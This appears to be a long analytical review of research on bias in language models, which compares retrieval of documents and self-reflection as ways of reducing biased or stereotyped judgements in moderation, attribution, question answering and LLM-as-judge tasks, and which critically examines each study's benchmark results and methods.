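In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (October 2026), Mazzoni and Failla put past cases directly into the input and left the verdict to the model. They tested two systems, Jev and Laya, which read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of writing an answer.

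Two of the tests use pairs of Reddit comments from the same discussion, where one comment broke a particular community rule and the other complied with it. A third uses sentences that may violate one of 41 Facebook policies on hate speech. The system has to name the exact rule or answer that no rule was broken. Exact-match accuracy is the share of cases it gets right, so naming the wrong rule counts as a mistake even if the comment broke a different one.

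The systems always received the full list of rules. The two conditions in the table differ only in whether the systems also received the five most similar past cases with their recorded outcomes.

| Exact-match accuracy (%) | Jev, rules only | Jev, with past cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, with past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| Wider set of Reddit communities | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
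| Facebook hate speech policies | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Jev gained 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 points, so past cases can help a system that makes its own decision. The second gain, on Reddit comments, is less impressive than it looks, because it took Jev from slightly below 50% to slightly above it. Half of the comments broke no rule, so a system that cleared every comment would score 50%.

The Facebook results are also detailed enough to work out the skew. With only the rules, both systems flagged far too many sentences. The published figures imply that Jev cleared about a third of the acceptable ones and Laya almost none. With past cases, Jev cleared nearly half of them and still flagged 96.5% of the violations, so its bias towards flagging did fall. Laya still flagged nearly everything, and its score rose because it named the right policy more often.

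Mazzoni and Failla gave both systems the same text in these comparisons, so the difference must lie in how the systems used it. On a set of 14,046 tweets, they measured how often each system scored a random offensive tweet higher than a random inoffensive one. Without past cases, Laya was slightly ahead of Jev, at 0.800 against 0.789, so the difference isn't simply due to Laya being weaker. With past cases, Jev rose to 0.816 and Laya fell to 0.702. Laya also called many more tweets offensive, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 52.9%. The past cases seem to have made Laya more likely to call tweets offensive without helping it tell them apart. On posts from the social network Bluesky, however, past cases made both systems better at ranking unsafe posts above safe ones, so they don't always hurt Laya.

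Higher accuracy can hide a stronger bias. Another version of Jev saw past cases but no written rules, and could choose only among the rules that those cases had broken. Its accuracy on the wider Reddit test rose to 58.3%, the best result of any version, but mostly because it had become more lenient. It cleared 90.0% of innocent comments, up from 63.2% when it had both the past cases and the full rules, but named the right rule for only 26.5% of the violations, down from 43.9%.

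Mazzoni and Failla warn that past decisions may reflect earlier moderators' inconsistencies and biases. None of these tests would detect that, because they measure agreement with the recorded decisions.

### Supplying the missing fact

If bias comes from missing knowledge, supplying the knowledge should remove it. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) test this fairly directly in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*. They built AttriBench, a set of nearly 8,000 quotations divided equally among White men, White women, Black men and Black women. They matched the quoted authors for fame, measured by the number of Google results for their names, because models recognise famous authors more easily.

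They then asked eleven models to summarise the context of each quotation, without asking who wrote it. The models often left out the author, and did so about 15 percentage points more often for Black women than for White men. In a second round, the prompt listed five quotations with their authors, always including the right one. The average gap fell to 4 points.

The table shows five of the models. Its last two columns also count answers that named the wrong author, so the two rounds aren't perfectly comparable.

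| Author missing (%) | White men, unaided | Black women, unaided | White men, with retrieval | Black women, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.1 | 63.9 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 54.4 | 68.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.5 | 78.4 | 4.9 | 8.4 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 29.1 | 42.1 | 15.1 | 25.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1 | 81.5 | 15.3 | 26.4 |

Retrieval did what its advocates would hope for GPT-5.1 and Claude. In six of the eleven models, the gap between White men and Black women shrank to 1.5 points or less. But five of those six now named nearly every author, which left little room for a gap. The sixth, DeepSeek-V3.1, still failed to name the right author for about 17% of the quotations by White men and 18% of those by Black women, but its gap shrank from nearly 17 points to 1.

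The gap often persisted in other models that still made many omissions. GPT-OSS-120B became much better at naming authors from every group, but its gap went from 10.4 points to 11.1. In a separate set of quotations balanced by race, its gap between White and Latino authors grew from 4 points to 16, and Llama-4 Maverick's grew from about 7 to 14. These models were given the right name and still used it less often for some groups, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

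This was also close to the easiest case for retrieval, because the prompt contained the exact answer. Forecasting is harder, because no news article contains next month's death toll. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4 and Llama-2 could forecast conflict in Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran between 2020 and 2024. For each month, the models had to estimate the number of deaths and choose one of four labels: escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace. With retrieval, they received a summary of news from the previous three months, two measures of how hostile events and coverage had been, and weekly death counts.

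Nemkova and colleagues conclude that retrieval significantly improves performance, but their results give this little support. GPT-4's figures for Ethiopia are identical with and without retrieval. Its figures for Israel with retrieval are identical to Llama-2's without it, so someone may have copied rows by mistake. In the other three countries, GPT-4's labelling accuracy was lower with retrieval, falling from 75% to 73% in Sudan, from 17% to 14% in Somalia and from 47% to 34% in Iran. Its average error in predicting deaths fell from 176 to 97 in Iran, but rose in Somalia and barely changed in Sudan.

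The study doesn't measure skew, but the Sudan figures suggest some. GPT-4's unaided scores are exactly what a model would get by choosing the most common label in all 59 months. With retrieval, it got one fewer month right, but it no longer gave the same answer every time, and the unweighted average of its F1 scores for the four labels rose from 0.21 to 0.33. The news may have made GPT-4 favour one label less without making its forecasts more accurate. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one country and one model.

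### Ordinary documents and stereotypes

Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found that retrieval can reduce stereotyping even when nobody has chosen the documents for that purpose. They gave Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, sentences with a blank and two words that could fill it. For a sentence about a chess player, for example, "Asian" fits the stereotype and "Hispanic" goes against it. Each sentence gets a score:

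bias = max(0, log P(stereotyped word) − log P(other word))

P is the probability the model assigns to each word. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 2.72 means the model assigns the stereotyped word about 15 times the probability of the other word, and a score of 2.3 means about 10 times.

For each sentence, a program retrieved five passages of about 250 words, either from Wikipedia or from a random sample of web pages. Parihar and Cheng also ran a version in which the model explained its reasoning step by step before answering.

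| Overall bias score | No documents | Wikipedia | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |

When Llama answered directly, without reasoning first, retrieval lowered its score for nine of the ten kinds of bias. The score for socioeconomic status rose from 2.07 to about 2.5. Llama's bias also fell on two other tests, in which Parihar and Cheng compared how it treated different groups in free-form writing. Reasoning hardly changed the scores without documents, but reasoning with documents produced the highest scores.

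Parihar and Cheng argue that varied passages disrupt the model's stereotyped associations, while reasoning restores them by making the model spell out a justification. They support this with correlations. Before retrieval, for instance, more positive responses tended to have lower bias scores, and most such correlations weakened once the model had documents.

But this doesn't show that variety was the cause. Perhaps any additional text lowers the model's confidence in its first choice. Wikipedia and the web sample worked about equally well, which Parihar and Cheng take as a sign that variety matters more than quality. We would also expect this result if the content hardly mattered. Adding random passages would have been a simple way to check, but they don't report doing so.

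The score makes this harder to settle because it counts every preference against the stereotype as zero. A model whose log difference is +4 on one sentence and −4 on another averages (4 + 0)/2 = 2, although it leans neither way overall. A model with a difference of +1 on both sentences averages only 1, although it leans toward the stereotype both times. Retrieval could therefore lower the score just by making the model less confident, and reasoning could raise it just by making the model more confident. The two free-writing tests don't have this flaw, so they make the benefit of retrieval somewhat more believable. The harm from reasoning lacks this support because Parihar and Cheng measured it only with the blanks.

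They also argue that the model's reasoning drew on the documents, because about 75% of the words in its explanations appeared in the retrieved passages. This is weak evidence, since the model would also repeat words from the passages if it were only using them to justify an answer it already leaned towards.

All of these results come from single runs, and the main ones come from one small model. When Parihar and Cheng repeated the blanks test with Mistral-7B, retrieval raised the bias score from 1.41 to 1.47 with Wikipedia and 1.56 with web text, though bias fell on the other two tests. It is too early to conclude that ordinary documents reduce stereotyping in general, or that reasoning would undo the benefit in current models, which developers train to reason.

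### Documents chosen to counter a stereotype

Other researchers don't leave the content to chance. Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debias RAG*, start with a store of stereotyped texts, which their system uses as examples of what to avoid. It works in three stages:

1. It finds the stereotyped texts closest to the question and reverses them by swapping words, such as one gender or profession for another. It keeps the rewritten versions that read most naturally.
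2. It adds ordinary documents related to the question, if the user has supplied any.
3. It discards texts that are too close to the stereotyped ones, ranks the rest and puts the best in the prompt.

The ranking uses a weighted sum:

score = w × relevance to the question + (1 − w) × distance from the stereotyped texts

The system adjusts the weight w as it runs.

Chu and colleagues tested this on StereoSet, where a model chooses between a stereotyped answer, its opposite and a meaningless one. A score of 50 means the model prefers the stereotype as often as the opposite. On questions about gender, Llama-3-8B scored 57.70 unaided, 58.93 with ordinary retrieval and 53.85 with DebiasRAG. Ordinary retrieval slightly increased the bias here, although Parihar and Cheng had found a reduction with a version of the same model and a test built partly from StereoSet. Both forms of retrieval also lowered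 the model's score for preferring meaningful answers, from 99.6 to about 92.

The improvement is hard to interpret because Chu and colleagues used StereoSet questions both to tune the ranking and to test the system. They also ran it on BB3-175B, a much larger model, with five other measures of bias. Three improved, but the other two got worse, rising from 29.7 to 33.9 and from 79.2 to 96.7. A simple prompting method lowered all five and nearly matched DebiasRAG on the three that DebiasRAG improved. For that model at least, the elaborate retrieval doesn't seem worth the added complexity.

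One DebiasRAG example raises a different concern. Given a sentence about a mother coming into the house, Llama originally wrote that she was cooking and cleaning. With DebiasRAG, it wrote that she started drinking beer and playing pool. A model could score a perfect 50 by replacing stereotypes with their opposites in half of its answers, even though those answers would still be guesses.

CatRAG, a system by Ranjan and colleagues, counters bias more gently. It retrieves three short factual statements, for example that many nurses are men. It also changes more than the prompt, altering the numbers that represent words inside the model to weaken links between gender and occupation.

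They tested retrieval on its own with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using a stereotype test like the one about the secretary. The bias score, where 0 means no bias, fell from 0.63 to 0.24, and accuracy rose from 48.9% to 65.3%. The full system reached 0.01 and 81.2%. The starting figures appear to be averages over four kinds of bias, while the others cover only gender. Compared with the model's own gender results of 0.59 and 52.3%, the gains from retrieval are a little smaller but still large.

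Some of that gain may come from CatRAG's prompt rather than the retrieved facts. The prompt tells the model to answer "Not enough information" when the evidence is insufficient, which is the right answer to many of the questions. Ranjan and colleagues write that they used the same prompts for every method, but they present this instruction as part of CatRAG, so it's unclear whether the unaided model received it. This matters because the model can't work out who the nurse in a particular story is from a statement that many nurses are men, which can at most discourage it from making assumptions.

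Both systems also depend on someone knowing the stereotype in advance. A collection of facts about nurses would not correct a model that wrongly predicts Russia will vote against a ceasefire.

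## The case for reflection: models that look for bias in their own judgements

Retrieval gives the model information it lacks. The case for reflection assumes instead that the model already has the information it needs to judge fairly but fails to use it. On this view, a judge model may be able to tell which of two answers is correct and still tend to pick the longer one, so asking it to look for this bias in its own verdict might be enough to correct it.

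Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, gives the simplest demonstration. Hills told GPT-4o to assign each word in a list to Sara or John. The model gave Sara words like "home", "children" and "wedding", and gave John "management", "salary" and "career". When Hills asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed gender stereotypes that weren't universally valid. It also chose an answer to a multiple-choice question about a disease of an invented organ, and said only after the same follow-up that the disease seemed fictional. Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results.

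These examples show that the model had the relevant knowledge, but not that it would judge better. It offered to revise the Sara and John list but didn't do so, and Hills didn't measure accuracy. Hills also reports no trials in which the first answer was right, which matters because a model trained to be agreeable might concede that it could be wrong about almost anything.

Huang and colleagues argued in 2024 that models can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Yin and colleagues reply that bias is a different kind of problem. A model that fails a hard problem may be unable to solve it, and rereading its answer won't change that. But when a confident tone sways a model's judgement, the model has something specific to look for and can ignore it.

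Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues' early study of small models, *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (2024), found that reflection added little or nothing on exam questions and school mathematics once the models had reasoned step by step. But when GPT-4o-mini reviewed responses about people's jobs, it caught 77.0% of those that needlessly assumed a gender and wrongly flagged only 5.7% of the others. Llama 3.2 3B was right 53.3% of the time on the same task, barely better than chance, so the case for reflection can't apply to every model.

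It can also be hard to tell whether a biased judgement comes from habit or from missing ability. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a chemistry question on which DeepSeek-R1 abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one that came with an expert's endorsement. The paper attributes this to models deferring to authority when they lack confidence. If so, a judge that stopped deferring might still not know the answer.

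### Three judges and seven biases

Yin and colleagues tested reflection on Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B, with 500 cases for each of seven biases. In most of the tests, the judge chooses between a correct answer and a wrong one with an attractive feature. For example, one question is what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The correct answer, that nothing in particular happens, is in plain words, while the wrong answer, that the phone dies, cites an invented paper. The test for position bias instead measures whether the judge makes the same choice when the answers swap places.

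The judge first gives a verdict without explaining it. It then acts as a critic, reading the question, the answers, its verdict and a definition of the bias. It reasons step by step about whether the bias influenced the verdict, then answers "yes" or "no". Finally, it reads this analysis and decides again. Yin and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the prompt describes the bias and the judge gives only one verdict.

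Each cell below gives the judge's scores with no help, with a warning beforehand, and after reflection. Each score is the percentage of choices that were correct or, for position bias, consistent.

| Attractive feature | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Position | 87.4 / 85.6 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 83.9 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 86.4 / 87.8 |
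| Majority opinion | 95.4 / 96.8 / 97.4 | 88.4 / 89.0 / 92.8 | 90.2 / 95.8 / 96.2 |
| Cheerful tone | 86.4 / 90.8 / 89.8 | 86.2 / 86.0 / 89.4 | 78.9 / 81.2 / 82.5 |
| Invented citations | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |
| Confident tone | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
| Polished formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |

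Reflection raised 20 of the 21 scores, with a median change of 3.8 points. The exception was gpt-oss-120b's position score. Warnings raised 13 scores and lowered 7. Some of the gains are too small to mean much, since Claude's position score after reflection varies between 91.2 and 92.6 in different parts of the paper. But 20 improvements out of 21 would be very unlikely by chance.

It's less clear that the judges became unbiased. In every test except position, the attractive feature always goes with a wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would get a perfect score on the citation test, even though it would have replaced one bias with another. The position test doesn't have this problem, and reflection helped two judges on it and slightly hurt the third.

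Some of the improvement may also come from the extra reasoning that a critique allows. The length test uses mathematics problems in which the correct answer is a bare number and the wrong one includes a paragraph of working. The judge has to solve the problem to know that the number is right, and the critique is its first chance to do so in writing. Gemma's gain of 15 points could come as much from working through the problem as from noticing a preference for length. Yin and colleagues didn't test a second attempt that made no mention of bias.

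### Whose verdict it is, and whether to name the bias

A critic might endorse a verdict because it recognises the verdict as its own. To check this, Yin and colleagues told Claude in one version that the judgement it was reviewing was its own, and in another that it came from a different model, keeping everything else the same. The scores differed by at most 0.8 points on any bias, so Claude doesn't seem to have favoured its own verdicts. However, the critic saw a verdict in both versions, so the comparison can't show whether seeing an earlier verdict influences the critic regardless of who made it.

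The standard method also requires someone to know which bias to look for. Yin and colleagues therefore tried two other versions on Claude. One asked whether "any systematic bias" had affected the verdict, and the other defined all seven biases without saying which was relevant. They conclude that general reflection works nearly as well as reflection on a specific bias.

That seems too generous, since the scores are close partly because Claude started so high. Averaged over the seven biases, naming the right one raised the score by 3.1 points, listing all seven raised it by 2.1, and asking the general question raised it by 1.8. About three-quarters of the general question's gain came from the position and cheerful-tone biases. On length, it gained 0.8 points, compared with 4.6 when the critic was told to look for length bias. This is also some evidence that extra thinking doesn't explain the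 whole gain, because the general critique let Claude do extra thinking too.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* suggests that the value of naming a bias depends on the task. It compared a prompt describing four biases with a general instruction to check for bias, both placed before the judgement. The judges also saw a misleading claim about what most people had chosen. On pairs of answers from a dataset of human preferences, the average accuracy of five models rose from 47% to 66% with the specific prompt and to 57% with the general one. On chemistry questions, it fell from 50% to 48% with the specific prompt but rose from 50% to 58% with the general one.

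### Why a warning worked better for invented citations

Without help, Claude gave 106 wrong verdicts on the citation test. Reflecting afterwards corrected 28 of them, while a warning beforehand corrected 62. Judging by the overall scores, the warning seems to have introduced about three new mistakes, but it still did much better than reflection.

Yin and colleagues found that the critic typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still judged the verdict unbiased. One question asked which link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. Claude, acting as the judge, chose the answer that the paper had documented a link between vaccination and autism. As the critic, it noted that the journal had retracted the paper and that the research was fraudulent. It then reasoned that the judge had probably chosen this answer because it addressed the question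 more directly, and found no bias.

The critic's task makes this mistake easy to make. The critic has to decide why the judge reached a verdict, and there is often an explanation other than bias. Its prompt also says to answer "no" in ambiguous cases. A warned judge has been told that a citation proves nothing, and only has to decide which answer is true. Asking the critic whether the chosen answer was true might therefore narrow the gap, but Yin and colleagues didn't try this.

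Another disadvantage of reflecting afterwards is that the first verdict remains in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 reassess 222 messages from a compliance system that an older model had labelled wrongly. It corrected 48 when it didn't see the old label, but only 25 when the prompt included the label and described the task as a repeat attempt. Describing the task as a revision without giving the label made almost no difference.

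Earlier labels could also create mistakes. Kapetanovic and colleagues themselves added a wrong label to another 219 messages. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without the label, but it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them after seeing it. When GPT-4.1 was told to disregard earlier judgements, it switched in only 7 of 163 cases. The same instruction didn't help when it had to give a numerical score, so the instruction isn't a reliable fix.

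The citation test may exaggerate the advantage of warnings, because it contains no cases in which the answer with citations is right. On length and formatting, reflection did better than a warning for all three judges. Most of the difficulty there may lie in checking the mathematics, and a warning that neat formatting proves nothing doesn't help a judge do that.

### A separately trained critic

Yin and colleagues designed their method as an alternative to the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, a separate model that acts as the critic. Yang, Bao and colleagues built the detector (*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, NeurIPS 2025) because they doubted that judges, especially weaker ones, could reflect well enough to correct deep-rooted biases.

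Yang and colleagues began with two versions of each question, an ordinary one and one with a misleading feature, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer the wrong answer. If a judge got the ordinary version right and the misleading version wrong, they labelled its verdict biased. This helps to separate bias from ignorance, since a judge that doesn't know the answer will often get both versions wrong. A reasoning model then wrote an analysis of each verdict, and the researchers kept the analyses whose conclusion matched the label. They used about 1,670 of these to train detectors with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. When a detector finds bias in a new verdict, the judge reads the detector's analysis and decides again.

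The 8-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight judges by an average of 37.2 points on length, 9.9 on majority opinion and 8.5 on cheerful tone. It also made them 7.2 points more consistent when the order of the answers was swapped. Yang and colleagues compared the detector with a warning on only one judge, Llama 3.1 70B. On the length test, the warning raised its accuracy from 56.2% to 57.6%, while the detector raised it to 94.0%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.4% with only the detector's yes or no, and to 91.2% with the detector's written reasoning.

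At least one of these gains is too large to come only from removing a bias. With the detector's help, Llama 3.1 8B went from 20.2% to 92.0% on the misleading versions of the length test. But it got both versions of a question right only 44.0% of the time, so it can't have been right on more than 52% of the ordinary versions. Removing its bias should have raised its score on the misleading versions to that level at most. Either the detector's analysis helped it solve the problems, or the model learned to pick the short answer, which was always correct in the misleading versions.

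Yin and colleagues tried the detector on the three biases its training hadn't covered. It lowered the score in five of nine combinations of judge and bias, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. They conclude that what it learned doesn't transfer reliably to new biases. But all five declines involved confident tone or formatting, and the detector helped every judge with invented citations. Its worst result came on position, a bias its training did cover, where Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4% and the other two judges also got worse. Unfamiliar biases therefore can't fully explain the poor results. The detector may help less with newer judges that can write good critiques themselves.

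### Removing the bias from the prompt

A model can also look for bias in its prompt before it makes a judgement. *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this, called self-adaptive cognitive debiasing. The model splits the prompt into sentences, marks any that might bias its decision, identifies the kind of bias and rewrites the prompt. It repeats these steps until it finds nothing more to change, then answers the question.

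Lyu and colleagues tested this by adding misleading sentences to questions about finance, medicine and law. One sentence said that most people chose the wrong answer, another said that 70% of answers in the test were the wrong option, and a third threatened severe punishment for choosing the right option if it proved mistaken. With all three added, GPT-4o got none of 100 medical questions right. After rewriting the prompts, it got 88 right. Identifying the kind of bias seems to have been important, because GPT-3.5's average accuracy on the legal questions was 84.6% with that step and 64.0% without it.

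Reflexion, the older method in which a model answers, reviews the attempt and tries again, did much worse. Its average accuracy was below that of the unaided model in 7 of 12 combinations of model and subject, although it helped GPT-4o in all three subjects. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the feedback carried the bias into the next attempt. Rewriting the prompt avoids this by removing the misleading sentence before the model answers.

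But this works only if the bias comes from something in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini's tendency to make Russia vote against resolutions came from its assumptions about Russia, and rewriting the resolutions wouldn't have changed those assumptions.

### Reflection compared with other prompts and with training

In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of prompt on seven models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One test uses short questions like the one about the secretary, where the text doesn't contain enough information to tell which of two people is the right answer. The other uses five-turn conversations. The score is the percentage of responses that don't follow a stereotype, and the table shows averages over the seven models.

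| Method | Short questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54 | 71 |
| Warning before answering | 63 | 92 |
| Reflection after answering | 79 | 91 |
| Rewriting the prompt first | 85 | 76 |
| Step-by-step reasoning to avoid bias, before answering | 86 | 96 |

Here, reflecting afterwards did much better than a warning on the short questions and about as well in conversations, so the result for invented citations doesn't show that warnings are better in general. Reasoning about bias before answering had the highest average on both tests, perhaps because it lets the model think before it has an answer to justify. Rewriting the prompt worked poorly in conversations, where Xu and colleagues found that it sometimes changed the meaning of the question.

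These scores don't distinguish good judgement from a new bias. On the short questions, a model that always guessed against the stereotype or never answered would score 100. A model that picked one of the two people at random would score 50, so the unaided average of 54 isn't clear evidence of bias either.

Xu and colleagues also retrained six of the models. On the short questions, these models averaged 55 before any correction and 79 with reflection. Training on examples of unstereotyped responses lowered the average to 51, while training on pairs of better and worse responses raised it to 58. A third technique, which trained a model to be biased and then subtracted the changes from the original weights, raised the average to 71. But it lowered scores on a reading comprehension test by 11 to 23 points in the four models they checked. They suggest that biases are scattered through a model's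 weights and are therefore difficult to remove without damaging other knowledge. The comparison is somewhat unfair to training, since all three methods used the same dataset of short sentence continuations, which are quite unlike the test questions.

Prompts also worked better in larger versions of Qwen 2.5, while the effect of training stayed about the same. We would expect this if prompts draw on knowledge that a model already has, because larger models usually have more of it.

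## The case that both methods leave bias in place or add to it

Both methods depend on material that may be biased. Retrieving past cases that are full of stereotypes should produce stereotyped answers. In reflection, the model that reviews a judgement is usually the model that made it, so whatever led it to the wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer.

### Filling the store with stereotypes

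Zhang and colleagues tested the claim about retrieval by controlling what the system could retrieve. Their questions came from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of short stories like the one about the secretary. They built three stores from 64,142 sentences about gender, race, age and religion, collected from nine datasets. The sentences came in pairs, one stating a stereotype ("women don't know how to drive") and the other reversing it ("men don't know how to drive"). One store held only the stereotypes, another only the reversals, and the third both. The system retrieved ten sentences for each question.

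The table shows the results for gender questions that the story doesn't answer. A score of 100 means the model always follows the stereotype, and a negative score means it leans the other way.

| Bias score | No documents | Stereotypes | Both kinds | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 7.3 | 15.6 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 5.7 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
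| Qwen 2.5 72B (instruct) | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

Stereotyped sentences raised the score of all 16 models, and for ten of them the increase was too large to attribute to chance. Scores rose even for the large Qwen model, which had almost no bias of its own, and for o4-mini, a reasoning model. The effect was about half as large when the story contained the answer as when it didn't.

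Zhang and colleagues also conclude that retrieval itself is a significant source of bias. The results for the mixed store don't really support this. With the main search method, the score rose for eight models and fell for the other eight, and the average hardly moved. Two other search methods raised the score of all five models tested with them, so the choice of search method may matter, though the content of the documents clearly matters more.

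In English, stereotyped sentences increased all four kinds of bias. Gender and race bias rose the most proportionally, while age bias was already high. For Chinese and Japanese, the researchers used machine translations of the same sentences and averaged the results over five models. In Chinese, the gender score rose from 9.0 to 31.8, religion from 1.1 to 9.9, race from 1.8 to 8.1 and age from 15.7 to 20.8. The Japanese test covers only gender, which rose from 1.5 to 11.2, and age, which fell slightly from 24.6 to 23.8.

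Self-RAG, a method that trains a model to decide when to retrieve and to check its own output, didn't stop documents from increasing bias. Without documents, a version built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a bias score of 7.0, compared with 10.0 for the ordinary model. Documents containing stereotypes raised its score to 17.6, and documents reversing those stereotypes raised it to 16.5. Perhaps any generalisation about men and women makes gender seem relevant to the question, even when it reverses a stereotype.

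Prompts that reduce bias can also stop working once stereotyped documents are present. One technique is to ask the question with neutral placeholders for the people, then again with their real descriptions. It lowered the same Qwen model's score from 10.0 to 0.7 without documents, but only from 24.0 to 23.0 with stereotyped documents. Having GPT-3.5 write a neutral summary of the documents first was more reliable. It lowered the scores of all four models tested, and the Qwen model's fell to 18.3. Zhang and colleagues favour retraining the model on pairs of more and less biased replies, but that lowered the score only to 21.7, so a summary seems better to try first.

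### Can unbiased documents make a model less fair?

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, make the stronger claim that retrieval can reduce fairness even after all the biased documents have been removed from the store. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models on BBQ, on continuing a conversation, and on predicting whether American students had scored high or low on the PISA reading test. They varied the share of biased documents in the store from none to all.

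Having 20% biased documents in the store was enough to produce biased answers. Biased documents could also affect answers on another subject. GPT-4o's answers about race became less fair when the store contained biased material about nationality, even though all the documents about race were fair. More surprisingly, even when the store contained no biased documents, all four models became less fair at predicting reading scores, and the two GPT models became less fair on BBQ questions about age, gender and socioeconomic status.

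The way Hu and colleagues built these clean stores partly explains the result. For BBQ, they took versions of the stories that do contain the answer and attached the correct answer to each. Every clean document therefore contained a question much like the one the model faced, with a particular person as the answer. When the model was then given a story that didn't contain the answer, it chose "unknown" less often. Hu and colleagues think the documents made the models more confident. A simpler explanation may be that the models followed the examples, in which the answer was always a person. A store that included some stories with "unknown" as the right answer might not have had this effect.

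For the reading scores, the documents were past cases, the records and results of other students. To make a biased store, the researchers gave every girl a high score and every boy a low one. The clean store seems to have kept the real scores, and girls do better than boys on this test on average. A model that learned from those records would predict high scores for girls more often than for boys. That difference would be unfair under statistical parity, one of the paper's measures, even if the predictions had become more accurate.

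The clean documents weren't prejudiced, but they were still lopsided, either in the kind of answer they contained or in the real differences they recorded. Deleting offensive material may therefore not be enough to make a document store safe, but this isn't evidence that retrieval harms fairness no matter what the documents contain.

### Why studies of retrieval disagree

Parihar and Cheng found that Wikipedia and web passages usually made Llama-3-8B less stereotyped, which seems to contradict the evidence above. The choice of model is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of Llama-3-8B.

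The documents differ much more. Zhang and colleagues retrieved single sentences, each a blunt generalisation about a group. Parihar and Cheng's passages were much longer, and most of the text probably had little to do with the stereotype in question. Long, loosely related passages may steer a model away from its first association, whereas ten short sentences repeating the association should strengthen it.

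The tests also allow different answers, so the same document could lower the bias score on one and raise it on the other. In Parihar and Cheng's main test, the model has to choose between two groups, so anything that makes it less sure of its choice tends to lower the score. BBQ allows "unknown" as an answer, so anything that makes the model more likely to name someone can raise the score if the model already leans towards the stereotype.

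The effect of retrieval varies somewhat between models. The mixed store raised GPT-3.5's gender score by 6 points and lowered that of a 13-billion-parameter Japanese model by 15. Retrieval can reduce or increase bias, and the store's contents are still the best guide to which to expect.

### The early evidence against self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues first made the case against reflection in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They had four models answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again. After two rounds, accuracy was lower for every model on every test. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school mathematics, and GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer in mathematics, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

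Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting successful self-correction had used the right answers to decide when to stop, so the model revised only its wrong answers. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on the everyday questions rose to 89.7% instead of falling. But those questions have five options, and a model that picked at random from the options it hadn't yet tried would have reached about 88% in two more attempts.

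They also point out that reflection uses several answers, so it is fairer to compare it with other methods that do the same. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated mathematics problems, producing nine responses per problem, were right 83.0% of the time, while a majority vote over nine separate answers was right 88.2% of the time.

However, Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning. They note that models can often tell whether a response is inappropriate, even when they can't find the error in a calculation. This is compatible with Yin and colleagues' argument that bias is easier to correct than faulty reasoning.

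### Overrating one's own work

A model that reviews its own work also has to judge it accurately. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how far models fail to do this. Six models translated sentences, wrote texts that had to include certain words, and solved mathematics problems. Each model then criticised and revised its work for up to ten rounds, keeping a revision only if it gave the new version a higher score.

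Their main measure of self-bias is the average overrating:

bias = average of (the model's score for its own work − the true score)

For translations, scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. An average can hide a lopsided pattern, so they add a second measure called distance skewness. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the individual overratings, then

skewness = 1 − (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ|) / (sum of |xᵢ + xⱼ|)

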